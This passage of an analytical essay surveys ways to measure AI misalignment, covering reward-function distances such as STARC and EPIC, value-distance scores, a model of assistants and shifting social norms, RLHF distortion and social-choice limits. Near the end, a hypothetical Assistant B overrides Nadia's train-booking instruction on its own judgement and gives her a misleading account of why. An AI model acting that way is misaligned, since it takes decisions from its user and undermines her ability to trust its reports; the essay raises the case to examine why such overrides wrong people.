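$$d(R_1,R_2) = \frac{1}{2}\,\left\lVert \frac{c(R_1)}{\lVert c(R_1)\rVert_2} - \frac{c(R_2)}{\lVert c(R_2)\rVert_2}\right\rVert_2$$

If $c(R)$ is zero everywhere, meaning that $R$ rates all policies equally, they leave it at zero.

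The main results about STARC concern a system that moves from one policy, $\pi_1$, to another, $\pi_2$, which the proxy $R_2$ rates at least as highly. Let $J_1$ be the average total of the true reward $R_1$, and suppose that $R_1$ does not rate all policies equally. Skalse and colleagues prove that there is a constant $U$ such that, for every such pair of policies,

$$\frac{J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2)}{\max_{\pi} J_1(\pi) - \min_{\pi} J_1(\pi)} \;\le\; U\, d(R_1,R_2)$$

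They also prove that there is a positive constant $L$ such that, for at least one of these pairs, the same fraction is at least $L\,d(R_1,R_2)$. The denominator is the whole range between the best and worst policies, as in Turner's proportional regret. If the distance is small, therefore, no change of policy that does not lower the proxy score can lose much of that range, and if the distance is large, at least one such change would.

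The reason can be shown geometrically. A policy can be described by how often it makes each possible step, with later steps counting for less. The policies available in an environment fill a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in that solid, and policies further along it score higher. If the directions of the true reward and the proxy are close, few changes of policy raise one reward and greatly lower the other. STARC distances in effect measure the angle between the two directions after projecting each onto the space the solid occupies.

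Any other distance with both guarantees is within constant factors of a STARC distance, so Skalse and colleagues regard the problem of measuring the distance between reward functions as essentially solved. EPIC has neither guarantee. Its bound on regret grows with the size of the true reward function, which can be very large even when the best and worst policies are nearly equal in value. A policy can then lose almost all the value that separates the best policy from the worst and still be well within EPIC's bound. Skalse and colleagues also construct reward functions that rank all policies alike in every environment but have an EPIC distance above zero, so a large EPIC distance doesn't imply that any loss is possible. In their simulations, STARC distances also tracked regret more closely than EPIC or DARD did.

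The proofs assume finitely many states and actions, all states reachable, and a fixed environment with known or at least observable dynamics. The assumption about the environment is a real concession. Gleave and colleagues had argued that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in arbitrary environments, because regret is always zero in an environment that ignores the system's actions. STARC avoids this problem by tying the distance to one environment, and if that environment ignores the system's actions, it correctly gives zero for every pair of objectives. But the distance may change when the system moves from the laboratory to the hospital. Skalse and colleagues reply that researchers can use the dynamics of the new environment and need only draw samples from it. That is a fair reply if researchers know where the system will be used, but part of the case against the rollout method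 was that they often don't. Some versions of STARC ignore the dynamics, but they have weaker guarantees.

### A choice between three actions

Suppose a system chooses once between actions A, B and C, whose true rewards are (1, 0.8, 0). One proxy, the AB proxy, swaps the values of A and B to give (0.8, 1, 0). Another, the BC proxy, swaps the values of B and C to give (1, 0, 0.8).

With only one choice to make, shaping can do no more than add the same constant to every action. Subtracting the average from each list removes it. The true rewards become (0.4, 0.2, −0.6), the AB proxy (0.2, 0.4, −0.6) and the BC proxy (0.4, −0.6, 0.2). Each of these lists has a length of $\sqrt{0.56} \approx 0.748$, so Skalse and Abate's formula gives

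$$d_{AB} = \frac{\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.2^2}}{2 \times 0.748} \approx 0.19, \qquad d_{BC} = \frac{\sqrt{0.8^2 + 0.8^2}}{2 \times 0.748} \approx 0.76$$

EPIC gives the same two numbers if it weights the three actions equally.

A system that maximises the AB proxy chooses B and loses 0.2. One that maximises the BC proxy chooses A and loses nothing, although the BC proxy is four times as far from the true objective.

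| | AB proxy (0.8, 1, 0) | BC proxy (1, 0, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the true rewards | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| Loss when the system maximises the proxy | 0.2 | 0 |
| Loss if A is unavailable | 0 | 0.8 |
| Largest loss from any move the proxy endorses | 0.36 | 0.96 |

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the distance bounds the worst case over pairs of policies, not the loss from the policy the system ends up with. A policy can be a mixture, such as choosing B 80% of the time and C the other 20%. This mixture scores 0.8 on the AB proxy, the same as A, so a system guided by that proxy could move from A to the mixture. The move lowers true utility from 1 to 0.64, a loss of 0.36, which is the largest loss possible from a move that doesn't lower the AB proxy score. With the BC proxy, the worst such move is from a mixture of 80% A and 20% B to choosing C every time. Both score 0.8 on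 the proxy, but true utility falls from 0.96 to 0.

The true rewards here range from 0 to 1, so these losses are already fractions of the range. Dividing them by the distances shows that, in this environment, $U$ must be at least 1.9 and $L$ can be at most about 1.27. The constants may be quite different in larger environments, and a designer who doesn't know them learns little from a distance of 0.19.

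The policies form a triangle with one action at each corner, and a system that maximises a proxy goes to the corner furthest in the proxy's direction. A slight turn from the true direction can change which corner is furthest, as with the AB proxy. The BC proxy is turned much further, but its furthest corner is still A. The loss from full maximisation therefore jumps between values as the proxy changes, while the worst case over all moves changes gradually.

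The distance is useful mainly to designers who can't predict which actions will be available or whether the system will find the proxy's maximum. If all three actions will always be available and the system is sure to find the maximum, the BC proxy is harmless and the distance is a poor guide. If A might run out, or if training might stop partway, the BC proxy is much more dangerous. Using the distance also assumes that the system carries out its own policy, which Alice's navigation app did not do.

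### Finding the objective to compare with

To calculate these distances, researchers need the true reward function, which they rarely have outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest two ways round this. One is to pay once for a large set of human data and build a reference reward from it. Distances obey the triangle inequality, so if the reference is within 0.05 of the truth and a learned reward is within 0.10 of the reference, the learned reward is within 0.15 of the truth. Researchers would still have to establish the 0.05 figure. The other is to train reward models by several methods and see which ones cluster together, on the grounds that models that agree are more likely to be right. However, the models could also agree because they all learned from annotators with the same blind spot.

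A third option is to infer people's objectives from what they do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this is hard. Different objectives can lead to the same behaviour, so behaviour alone may not show which one a person has. Any inference also needs an assumption about how people turn objectives into actions, and the standard assumptions are crude. For example, most methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, though much behavioural research suggests they don't. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, they measure the errors with STARC and conclude that even a very mild mistake in such an assumption can produce a very large error in the inferred reward function. An AI system's objective could thus be almost identical to the one researchers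 inferred for its users and still be far from what the users want.

In large environments, researchers have to estimate the distance between two reward functions from samples, even when both functions are known. Skalse and colleagues did this for a simulated robot arm, on a scale from 0 to 2. They compared the true reward with a shaped version of itself, which should be at distance 0, and got 0.90. They attributed this to noise, which the calculation turns into extra distance. The estimates still put four alternative reward functions in the expected order, from the shaped version (0.90) to the exact opposite of the true reward (1.71). Sampled distances may therefore be good enough to rank objectives, but their absolute size is unreliable.

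### Distances between values

People usually describe what they want in terms such as fairness, privacy or safety rather than as a reward function, and some researchers have tried to measure alignment in those terms. The theorems about EPIC and STARC do not apply to these measures, so any link between them and loss needs separate support.

The philosophers Martin Peterson and Peter Gärdenfors proposed a geometric account in 2023. It rests on Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces, in which distance represents dissimilarity and a concept occupies a region. People can judge how similar cases are, and a standard statistical technique turns their judgements into a map. Privacy, for instance, would cover a region around its clearest cases. Researchers can then measure how far the regions implied by an AI system's judgements differ from those implied by people's judgements.

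This approach doesn't require converting fairness or privacy into utility, which is an advantage for anyone who doubts that they can be converted. But without that conversion, the geometry alone doesn't determine how bad a given distance is. A system could misjudge a hundred trivial cases close to the edge of a region, or a single case that ruins someone's life. The link to utility is neither proved nor tested here, though a defender could say the account doesn't need one, because failing to respect privacy is a form of misalignment whatever its effect on welfare.

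*Interpretation as Linear Transformation* (2025) gives each agent its own value space and represents a concept as an arrow in that space, whose length reflects how much the concept matters to that agent. But this length does not measure what another agent loses.

Other distances are simpler. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compares the values that a language model states with the values that its actions express. For each of ten values, the model's stance is −1 (against), 0 (neutral or absent) or 1 (for). If $v_k$ is the stated stance on value $k$ and $a_k$ the stance in action, the distance is

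$$\bar D = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{10} |v_k - a_k|$$

A model that claims to support a value and then acts against it scores 2/20, or 0.1. So does a model that claims to support two values and acts neutrally on both. All ten values carry the same weight, so acting against the claimed value a user cares about most adds no more to the score than acting against one she barely cares about. This may be fine for detecting hypocrisy, which is roughly the measure's purpose, but the score doesn't measure loss. It also compares the model's actions with its own statements, not with anyone else's values.

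### Changes from one state to the next

Carles Sierra and co-authors took a different approach in 2021. They asked whether following a norm, such as a speed limit, moves the world towards states that a value favours. Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, build on this work with a general formula. Let $P$ be the set of paths that the world could take under norm $n$, and let $\text{Pref}_v(s,s')$, between −1 and 1, be the change in how well the world satisfies value $v$ when it moves from state $s$ to $s'$. The norm's degree of alignment is the average change per step, averaged again over paths:

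$$D(n,v) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\frac{1}{|p|}\sum_{(s,s') \in p} \text{Pref}_v(s,s')$$

Barez and Torr give the example of a self-driving car that can be in a safe state, an unsafe state or an accident. Under the norm "always drive slow", the car stays in the safe state, so the score is 0. Under "drive fast when safe", it can go from safe to unsafe (−0.2) and from unsafe to an accident (−0.4). They put the average over four possible paths at about −0.22, so driving slowly is better aligned with safety.

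That is the right answer, but the formula would give odd answers in other cases. It scores changes, not levels, so a car that starts in an unsafe state and stays there gets 0, the same as one that is always safe. It also averages over steps, so an accident counts for less on a longer path. The same fall of 0.6 over 100 steps averages −0.006. Finally, the formula treats all paths as equally likely. Barez and Torr give the step from an unsafe state to an accident a probability of 0.6, but a probability of one in a million would give the same score.

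Barez and Torr acknowledge several of these simplifications, including the equal weights, and suggest adding probabilities. If the measure also scored states instead of changes, it would come close to expected utility. It would then belong to the outcome view, since it would measure where the car ends up, not what the car is trying to achieve. For now, the link to utility is an assumption built into the preference scores, and Barez and Torr say that the formula has not been empirically validated.

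### When people's values also move

The measures so far compare an AI system with a fixed target. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study what happens when the target moves. The three researchers, at Google DeepMind, model a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each user's values are a point $V$ in a space with many dimensions. The assistant's picture of those values is another point, $M$, and the values that would serve the user best in current social conditions are a third, $E$. With their default settings, the chance $P$ that the user relies on the assistant, and the utility $U$ that results, are

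$$P = e^{-5\lVert V-M\rVert^2}, \qquad U = (1-P)\,e^{-2\lVert V-E\rVert^2} + P\,e^{-2\lVert M-E\rVert^2}$$

The distance between the user and the assistant determines how much the user trusts the assistant, and therefore how much they use it. The utility of a task depends on the distance between $E$ and whoever carries out the task, whether the user or the assistant.

In this model, a user can get a poor result even when her assistant is close to her. Suppose a user is at distance 1 from $E$, and her assistant is also at distance 1 from $E$ but only 0.1 from her. She relies on it about 95% of the time and gets a utility of about 0.14, where 1 is the maximum. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, because the close match between user and assistant keeps her using it while both are poorly matched to the world. An assistant exactly at $E$ could help her far more, but it would be at distance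 1 from her values, so she would use it less than 1% of the time and her utility would still be about 0.14.

The assistant also influences the user. At each step it closes a share $\lambda$ of the gap to her values, while she moves a share $\alpha$ of the way towards its picture of her and a share $w$ towards $E$. If $E$ drifts at a steady speed $v$, the three points end up moving together. The assistant trails the user by $v/\lambda$, and the user trails $E$ by

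$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

With $v = 0.002$, $w = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, a user whom the assistant does not influence trails $E$ by 0.04. At $\alpha = 0.5$ she trails it by 0.24, and total utility falls from about 0.99 to 0.87. The distance between her and the assistant is 0.02 in both cases, so monitoring only that distance would not reveal any of the loss.

Tomašev and colleagues prove that, in this setting, the total error always rises with $\alpha$. They call $\alpha$ "alignment strength", a term they admit is unusual. It measures how strongly the assistant pulls the user back towards her past values, so the theorem doesn't show that closer alignment in the ordinary sense makes people worse off. A higher $\lambda$, which keeps the assistant closer to the user, reduces the loss. In their simulations of 1,000 users, after a sudden large change in social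 conditions, users with a weak pull of 0.1 recovered quickly, while those with a pull of 0.5 stayed far from $E$ and went on using their assistants. Letting the pull weaken and the assistant learn faster after such a change largely solved the problem, but a real assistant would need to detect that $E$ had moved.

The theorem is proved, but Tomašev and colleagues assume the links from distance to trust and from distance to utility, including their exponential form. The simulations test how the model behaves, but not whether people behave that way. The paper offers some evidence for the pull, citing an experiment in which short conversations with an AI model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. This supports the claim that assistants can change what users think, but not that they draw users back towards their own past values.

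The curve for trust should be easier to test, since researchers can observe how often people use an assistant and ask how well it seems to share their values. Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, developed a 13-item questionnaire that asks whether an AI system seems to understand the user's values and act on them. They tested it on 607 people and found it reliable, but it measures how aligned a system seems, which may differ from how aligned it is. Tomašev and colleagues allow for this by adding a term for sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter and agree, which makes users underestimate the gap. At a distance of 0.5, people would use an honest assistant 29% of the time. If sycophancy cancels 90% of the gap's effect, that rises to 88%.

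The utility curve is harder to defend because it assumes that people do better the closer their values are to whatever current conditions reward. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that social change can be harmful, for example when it erodes protections for human rights. In that case, the model would assign a loss to every user who kept her old values and treat an assistant that helped her keep them as the cause.

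## The view that losses must be counted person by person

Tomašev and colleagues give every user a separate assistant, but many AI systems make one choice for everyone they affect. If those people disagree, each has their own true utility function, and designers must combine them. Most of the measures so far assume a single function, which could at best be an average of these. Supporters of the person-by-person view object that an average doesn't show who bears a loss, and that common training methods may not even maximise the average.

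Suppose an AI system at a railway station has to announce platform changes either over loudspeakers (option A) or on screens (option B). Of 100 passengers, 60 value A at 0.6 and B at 0.5. The other 40 can't make out the loudspeakers, so they value A at 0 and B at 1. A wins a vote by 60 to 40, but its average utility is much lower:

$$\text{A: } 0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.36, \qquad \text{B: } 0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.70$$

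The vote gives a slight preference the same weight as a strong one. Choosing A gives each of the 60 passengers a gain of 0.1 and costs each of the other 40 a full point. A system that predicted every vote perfectly and followed the majority would still have a regret of 0.34. (If it could instead message each passenger in the form they prefer, the average would rise to 0.76, so disagreement is costly mainly where people have to share one choice.)

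### Distortion

Voting theorists use the term distortion for the worst-case version of this shortfall. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, apply it to the training of language models. For a method $f$ and a population $\mathcal{D}$ of people with different utilities, it is

$$\text{dist}(f) = \sup_{\mathcal{D}} \frac{\max_x \text{AvgUtil}(x)}{\text{AvgUtil}(f)}$$

A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best average. At the station, the ratio is 0.70 / 0.36, so majority voting has a distortion of at least 1.94.

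Classical voting theory assumes that people always pick the option they prefer, which tells us nothing about how much they prefer it. Gölz and colleagues assume that people make mistakes, and make fewer of them when more is at stake. With utilities between 0 and 1, person $i$ picks $x$ over $y$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,[u_i(x) - u_i(y)]\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably people's choices follow their utilities. At $\beta = 0$, they choose at random. Someone who values $x$ at 1 and $y$ at 0 picks $x$ 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 99.3% of the time at $\beta = 5$.

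The mistakes help because people with weak preferences make more of them. At $\beta = 10$, the 60 passengers pick the loudspeakers only 73% of the time and the other 40 almost never pick them, so the screens win 56% of all comparisons. The loudspeakers win most comparisons only if $\beta$ exceeds about 16.

However, the mistakes do not reveal the full strength of a preference. At $\beta = 5$, a preference of 0.1 moves the probability 12 points away from an even chance, and a preference of 1 moves it 49 points. A preference ten times as strong therefore counts only four times as much. In an example with many options, about 20% of people value one option at 1 and the rest at 0, while everyone else values that option at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The first option is worth about 0.20 on average and the others about 0.08, but with the right group sizes every option wins exactly half its comparisons.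 The data then look like coin tosses, and no method can find the best option, however many people answer.

From this kind of case, Gölz and colleagues derive a distortion that no method can beat if each person makes only one comparison and there are many options:

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

For large $\beta$ this is about $\beta/2$. If each person makes several comparisons, an elaborate method might do better by looking for patterns in each person's answers, but the two methods that Gölz and colleagues mainly compare don't look for these patterns.

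Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits one reward function to everybody's comparisons, as if a single person had made them all, and then trains the model to earn a high reward. Without any constraint on this training, the model ends up always giving the answer that wins the largest share of its comparisons. Nash learning from human feedback uses no reward function and instead looks for a policy whose answers would win at least half of their comparisons against the answers of any other policy.

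| $\beta$ | Chance of picking an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF without a limit on change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Nash learning achieves the best possible bound on distortion. For large $\beta$, the distortion of RLHF is between about $\beta$ and $\beta^2/4$, at least twice that of Nash learning.

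The bounds differ because of what each method compares. Let $p(x \succ y)$ be the share of comparisons that $x$ wins against $y$. Although $\sigma$ is curved, a straight line limits how far this share can rise above one half:

$$p(x \succ y) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \beta\big[\tfrac14\,\text{AvgUtil}(x) - \ell\,\text{AvgUtil}(y)\big], \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\beta)-\frac12}{\beta}$$

The Nash policy $x$ wins at least half its comparisons against every policy, including the policy $y$ with the highest average utility. The left side is therefore at least zero, so the average utility of $y$ is at most $1/(4\ell)$ times that of $x$, which is the bound above. RLHF instead evaluates both its own choice and the best option by comparing them with everything else in the data. The curve can cause an error in each evaluation, so the proof multiplies by $1/(4\ell)$ twice.

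These are worst cases, assuming unlimited data and the same $\beta$ for everyone. Nash learning might do no better for a given population. With only two options, it chooses the one that wins most comparisons, so at $\beta = 20$ it would also choose the loudspeakers.

### Limiting how far the model can move

Developers usually limit how far the trained model can move from the one they started with. They measure the difference by KL divergence, which is large when the new model often gives answers that the old one rarely gave. Gölz and colleagues prove that such a limit can make the distortion of RLHF grow exponentially with $\beta$.

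In a numerical example of their construction, $\beta$ is 10 and nearly everyone values answer $a$ at 0.1, $b$ at 0 and $c$ at 1. Three people in 10,000 instead value $b$ at 1 and both $a$ and $c$ at 0. Almost all the comparisons involve $c$, which nearly always wins. The few exceptions come disproportionately from the people who like $b$, so $b$ beats $c$ about 3.5 times in 10,000 and $a$ beats $c$ about 2.7 times. RLHF therefore gives $b$ a higher reward than $a$, even though the average value of $a$ is about 0.1 and that of $b$ is only 0.0003.

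Without the limit, this mistake would do no harm, because $c$ has the highest reward and the model would learn to give it. But suppose the starting model gives $c$ so rarely that the limit keeps its probability negligible. RLHF then shifts almost all the remaining probability to $b$, which is worth over 300 times less than $a$. Nash learning keeps its bound because it uses direct comparisons between $a$ and $b$, and $a$ wins 73% of them.

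The example requires people to compare answers very different from those the starting model tends to give. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the compared answers come from the starting model itself; they can show only that the distortion then reaches about $\beta$. However, if the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently, RLHF can have unlimited distortion at a fixed $\beta$. They suggest this could affect Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by users' votes, because it shows new and highly ranked models more often.

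### Who gains and who loses

Distortion gives one number for a whole population, whereas *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* breaks the loss down by person. It describes each option by features, such as length or caution, and each person's preferences by a list of weights on those features, $\theta_n$. A system's impact, $\psi$, lists how much its choices shift each feature on average, compared with choosing at random between two options. A person's welfare relative to random choice is the sum of each weight times the matching shift, $\theta_n \cdot \psi$.

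If $\psi^*$ is the impact with the highest average welfare, the impact gap is $\Delta\psi = \psi^* - \psi_{\text{RLHF}}$. With $\bar\theta$ as the average of everyone's weights,

$$\text{average loss} = \bar\theta \cdot \Delta\psi, \qquad \text{loss to person } n = \theta_n \cdot \Delta\psi$$

A person's loss can be negative, in which case she gains from the system's failure to maximise the average.

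At the station, the only feature is whether an announcement uses the loudspeakers. The 60 passengers give this feature a weight of 0.1 and the other 40 give it a weight of −1, so the average weight is −0.34. Always using the loudspeakers has an impact of 0.5, and never using them has the ideal impact of −0.5, so the gap for a system that always uses them is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1. Multiplying this gap by the weights gives a loss of 1 for each of the 40 and a gain of 0.1 for each of the 60, which is an average loss of 0.34.

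RLHF does less damage in this model than in the one Gölz and colleagues use, because here the trained system does not maximise the reward. It has the same effect as picking an annotator at random for each question and following that person's choice. If the passengers never make mistakes, the system uses the loudspeakers 60% of the time. The gap is −0.6, so the average loss falls to about 0.20 and each of the 40 loses 0.6.

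With more features, people can lose or gain without belonging to any obvious group. Suppose the ideal system would be more cautious by 0.3 and less brief by 0.1. Someone with weights of 1 on caution and 2 on brevity loses 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. Someone with the same weight on caution but 4 on brevity gains 0.1.

The researchers estimated such weights for 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers, using 15 features. Some of these people fared worse under RLHF than they would have under random choice. So did some people under the system that maximised average welfare, which shows that maximising the average doesn't prevent individual losses. It is less certain which people fared worse. When the researchers refitted the preferences with curved instead of straight-line utilities, people's estimated welfare correlated at 0.79 with the original estimates.

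They also measured the average loss from letting a randomly chosen person decide, which is the result RLHF converges to when annotators make no mistakes. For the chatbot answers, the loss was 26% of the best attainable gain over random choice. It was about 16% for decisions about who should receive a kidney, where people mostly agreed on what counts in a patient's favour, and about 42% for trolley problems, where they disagreed much more.

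### Aligned with whom, and on what

These calculations cover only the people whose preferences someone has collected. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that alignment is always a matter of degree and relative to particular people, so we should ask whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". One of his examples is software that predicts where crime will occur. It learns from arrest records, which partly reflect where the police used to patrol, so it sends officers back to the same neighbourhoods, whose residents have the least power to correct the software. If only police officers rated its predictions, its distortion could be 1, and that figure would not include the residents' losses.

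LaCroix expects alignment to get harder as systems become more general and affect more kinds of people, because those people's interests conflict more often. He contrasts general-purpose models with AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and has a narrow target that few people dispute. He offers this as a hypothesis about structure, not a theorem. He does not settle whose procedure for resolving the conflicts would be legitimate. Some of the losses he has in mind have no market price.

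Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, turn "for whom" into a number. They take a population that can include both people and AI systems, and ask how likely two randomly chosen members are to have conflicting goals on a given issue. If $c_{ij}$ is the conflict between the goals of $i$ and $j$, and $w_i$ is how much $i$ cares about the issue, both from 0 to 1, the score is the average over all pairs of

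$$c_{ij}\sqrt{w_i\,w_j}$$

In their example, the population is a shopper, a retailer and the retailer's recommender system. The three parties' goals are roughly compatible for groceries, and the score is 0.09. For household goods, the shopper wants to avoid impulse purchases while the recommender's goal is to maximise the bill, and the score is 0.42. The average of 0.26 would hide that most of the conflict is over household goods. The conflict values and weights are illustrative, not measured.

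Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not measure whether anyone ends up better or worse off. Suppose everybody at the station has a weight of 1 and the two options conflict completely. Adding an AI system that favours loudspeakers gives a score of 0.483, while adding one that favours screens gives 0.487. The system that favours screens has the better average outcome, but it scores as slightly more misaligned because more people disagree with it. If the 60 passengers each have a weight of only 0.1, to reflect their smaller stake, the scores become 0.158 and 0.154, and the order reverses. The score can therefore be lower for the system with the better outcome, but only if the weights already reflect how much each person stands to lose.

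### Comparing one person's utility with another's

A sceptic could object that nobody can know these stakes, because a person's preferences don't fix the scale of her utilities. If we divide the utilities of the 40 passengers by ten, they still prefer screens, but the average for screens falls from 0.70 to 0.34, below the 0.36 for loudspeakers, so following the majority now produces a small gain instead of a loss.

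Data on choices cannot settle which scale is right. In the model of noisy comparisons, dividing a passenger's utilities by ten and multiplying her $\beta$ by ten leaves the probability of each choice unchanged. Gölz and colleagues avoid this problem by giving everyone the same $\beta$, which assumes that people who choose equally consistently have the same amount at stake. A careful person with mild preferences would then count for too much. Sharing one $\beta$ also gives people a reason to exaggerate. *Algorithmic Impact* proves that an RLHF annotator whose choices are noisy can gain by answering as if her preferences were stronger than they are.

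Rescaling everyone's utilities so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1 doesn't solve the problem either. With only two options at the station, loudspeakers would then score 0.6 and screens 0.4, the same as their shares of the vote.

A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 offers some support for adding up utilities. If a society's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility, and it is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, it must rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The theorem doesn't supply the weights, but a rough idea of them is often enough. Screens remain better on average unless a point of utility for one of the 40 counts for less than 15% of a point for one of the 60, so someone who is unsure whether the right figure is 50% or 200% can still be confident that the loudspeakers are a mistake.

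We can also protect individuals without comparing them with each other. *Algorithmic Impact* describes several floors that a designer could set for each person's welfare before maximising the average. One requires that nobody does worse than under random choice. Another lets each person lose no more than a fixed share of her largest possible gain over random choice. Both compare each person only with herself, but choosing among the systems that meet them may still require comparing people with each other. A designer could instead make the worst-off person as well off as possible, which requires knowing who is worst off. The table applies these rules to a station that can divide its announcements between loudspeakers and screens.

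| Rule | Share over loudspeakers | Utility for each of the 60 | Utility for each of the 40 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 0% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Nobody loses more than half her best possible gain | 25% | 0.525 | 0.75 | 0.615 |
| Best for the worst-off | 45% | 0.545 | 0.545 | 0.545 |
| Nobody worse off than under random choice | 50% | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Majority vote | 100% | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.36 |

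Protecting everyone from any loss lowers average utility by 0.17 here, and the only benefit is that each of the 60 passengers avoids a loss of 0.05. In the chatbot data, average welfare also fell as the floor rose, and most of the drop came from accommodating a small number of people.

The no-one-worse-off rule also depends heavily on the baseline. If the station already uses only loudspeakers, any move towards screens makes the 60 passengers slightly worse off, so the rule forbids it and the average stays at 0.36. *Algorithmic Impact* suggests relaxing the rule by letting people accept a personal loss if the gain to society is large enough. The 60 would accept screens if they gave average welfare a weight of at least 23% and their own welfare the rest. But this uses the average again, which requires comparing welfare between people.

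### Impossibility theorems

Even if we could compare utilities perfectly, some theorems suggest that no single ranking of outcomes would be acceptable. Eckersley (2019) reviews them in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*. The most famous is Arrow's theorem, that no voting system can turn individual rankings into a satisfactory ranking for society. Eckersley thinks it may not apply to AI systems, because it assumes that people's preferences are incomparable. If a system can learn even roughly how much each option matters to each person, it has information that individual rankings don't contain.

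He is more worried about theorems from population ethics, which don't rely on that assumption. The simplest, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, combines four plausible principles. Suppose a welfare level of 90 is very high, and a level of 3 is very low but still makes life worth living.

1. Start with 100 people at 90. Raising them to 91 and adding 10,000 people at 1 does not make things worse, because nobody loses and the new lives are worth living.
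2. If the added group is large enough, putting all 10,100 people at 2 is at least as good, because everyone is now equal.
3. Putting all 10,100 people at 3 is better still, because everyone gains.
4. But the original 100 people at 90 are at least as good as any population at 3.

The first three steps imply that the large population is better than the small one, but the fourth implies that it is not. Any utility function that ranks all populations must therefore violate at least one of these principles.

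The passengers at the station are a fixed group, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. It matters for choices that affect who will exist. Eckersley points out that software for allocating medical care already makes such choices, because it trades off people's length of life, quality of life and fertility. He also expects similar conflicts between goods such as freedom, knowledge and fairness. Researchers had begun to prove impossibility results about fairness when he wrote, but his claim about the other goods is a conjecture.

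Learning the objective from people would not remove the conflict, because their pairwise choices can form the same circle. Philosophers often respond by giving up one of the principles, and some accept that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a small, very happy one. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any such answer into an AI system while people disagree so much about it. He prefers objectives that leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, or that assign a probability to one being better than the other. At least two steps of the circle have to be uncertain, because if only one were, the others would together imply how to rank its two outcomes.

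The same approach works for comparisons between people. If we accept any exchange rate between 50% and 200% for the 40 passengers' utility, screens are better at every rate, and choosing loudspeakers causes a loss whose size depends on the rate. If we also accept rates down to 10%, neither option is better at every rate, and regret has no definite value because there is no agreed best option to measure from. The station must still choose a way to announce its trains. Eckersley suggests that a system in this position could do nothing, ask a human, choose at random or search for an option that is clearly better, but he considers none of these ideal.

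## The view that misalignment can wrong people without making them worse off

Nadia asks her AI assistant to book the 6 a.m. train to her brother's town, or the 8 a.m. if the earlier one is full. Assistant A tries the 6 a.m., finds it full and books the 8 a.m. Assistant B never tries the 6 a.m. It estimates that two more hours of sleep would be better for her, so it books the 8 a.m. and tells her that the earlier train was full, which happens to be true. With either assistant, Nadia reads the same message, pays the same fare and catches the same train, and she never finds out how B made the booking.

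On the outcome view, she has lost nothing. Expected loss already covers the risk that B will do the same on a day when the 6 a.m. has seats and she badly needs to be on it. To set that risk aside, assume that B is always right about what is good for her. Her expected loss from using B instead of A is then zero, or even negative.

Anyone who still thinks that B wronged her needs another reason, such as her authority over her own affairs, the power that someone holds over her, how someone chose B's values, or the limits of preferences as a measure of what matters to her.

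### Autonomy and harmless trespass

John Stuart Mill's harm principle allows a society to restrict people's conduct only to prevent harm to others. Ripstein (2006), in *Beyond the Harm Principle*, wants to replace it with a "sovereignty principle", named after Mill's remark that each individual is sovereign over his body and mind. In one of his cases, a man lets himself into a stranger's house while the owner is at work, naps in the bed and leaves without damaging anything. The owner never finds out and is no worse off, yet most liberals would want the law to forbid such a visit.

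Ripstein, in *Property and Sovereignty*, describes an owner as someone who gets to tell others what to do within the scope of what she owns. The trespasser wronged the owner by using her house without permission, whether or not he damaged it. Nadia's travel plans are not property, but they are hers to decide, and B took that decision from her. If she had told B to book whichever train it thought best, the same booking would have wronged nobody. The wrong therefore depends on what she authorised, so an evaluator could not detect it from her ticket alone.

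A defender of the harm principle might say that secret overrides usually do harm, even if this one didn't. That is a good reason to ban them in general, but it rests on what such acts do to other people or on other days, not on what B did to Nadia. *Sovereignty and Consent*, a 2023 book chapter, notes that supporters of the harm principle often rely on personal sovereignty themselves to determine how the principle applies. Critics respond that sovereignty then provides the whole justification and the appeal to harm adds nothing.

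The two principles differ in how easily researchers can measure losses. Harm comes in amounts, but it's less clear that trespass does. A ten-minute nap and a three-hour nap are both trespasses, and the second isn't obviously eighteen times as bad. Researchers could count how often an assistant overrides its users, but that count would give Nadia's train the same weight as a patient's refusal of surgery.

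### Power that nobody uses

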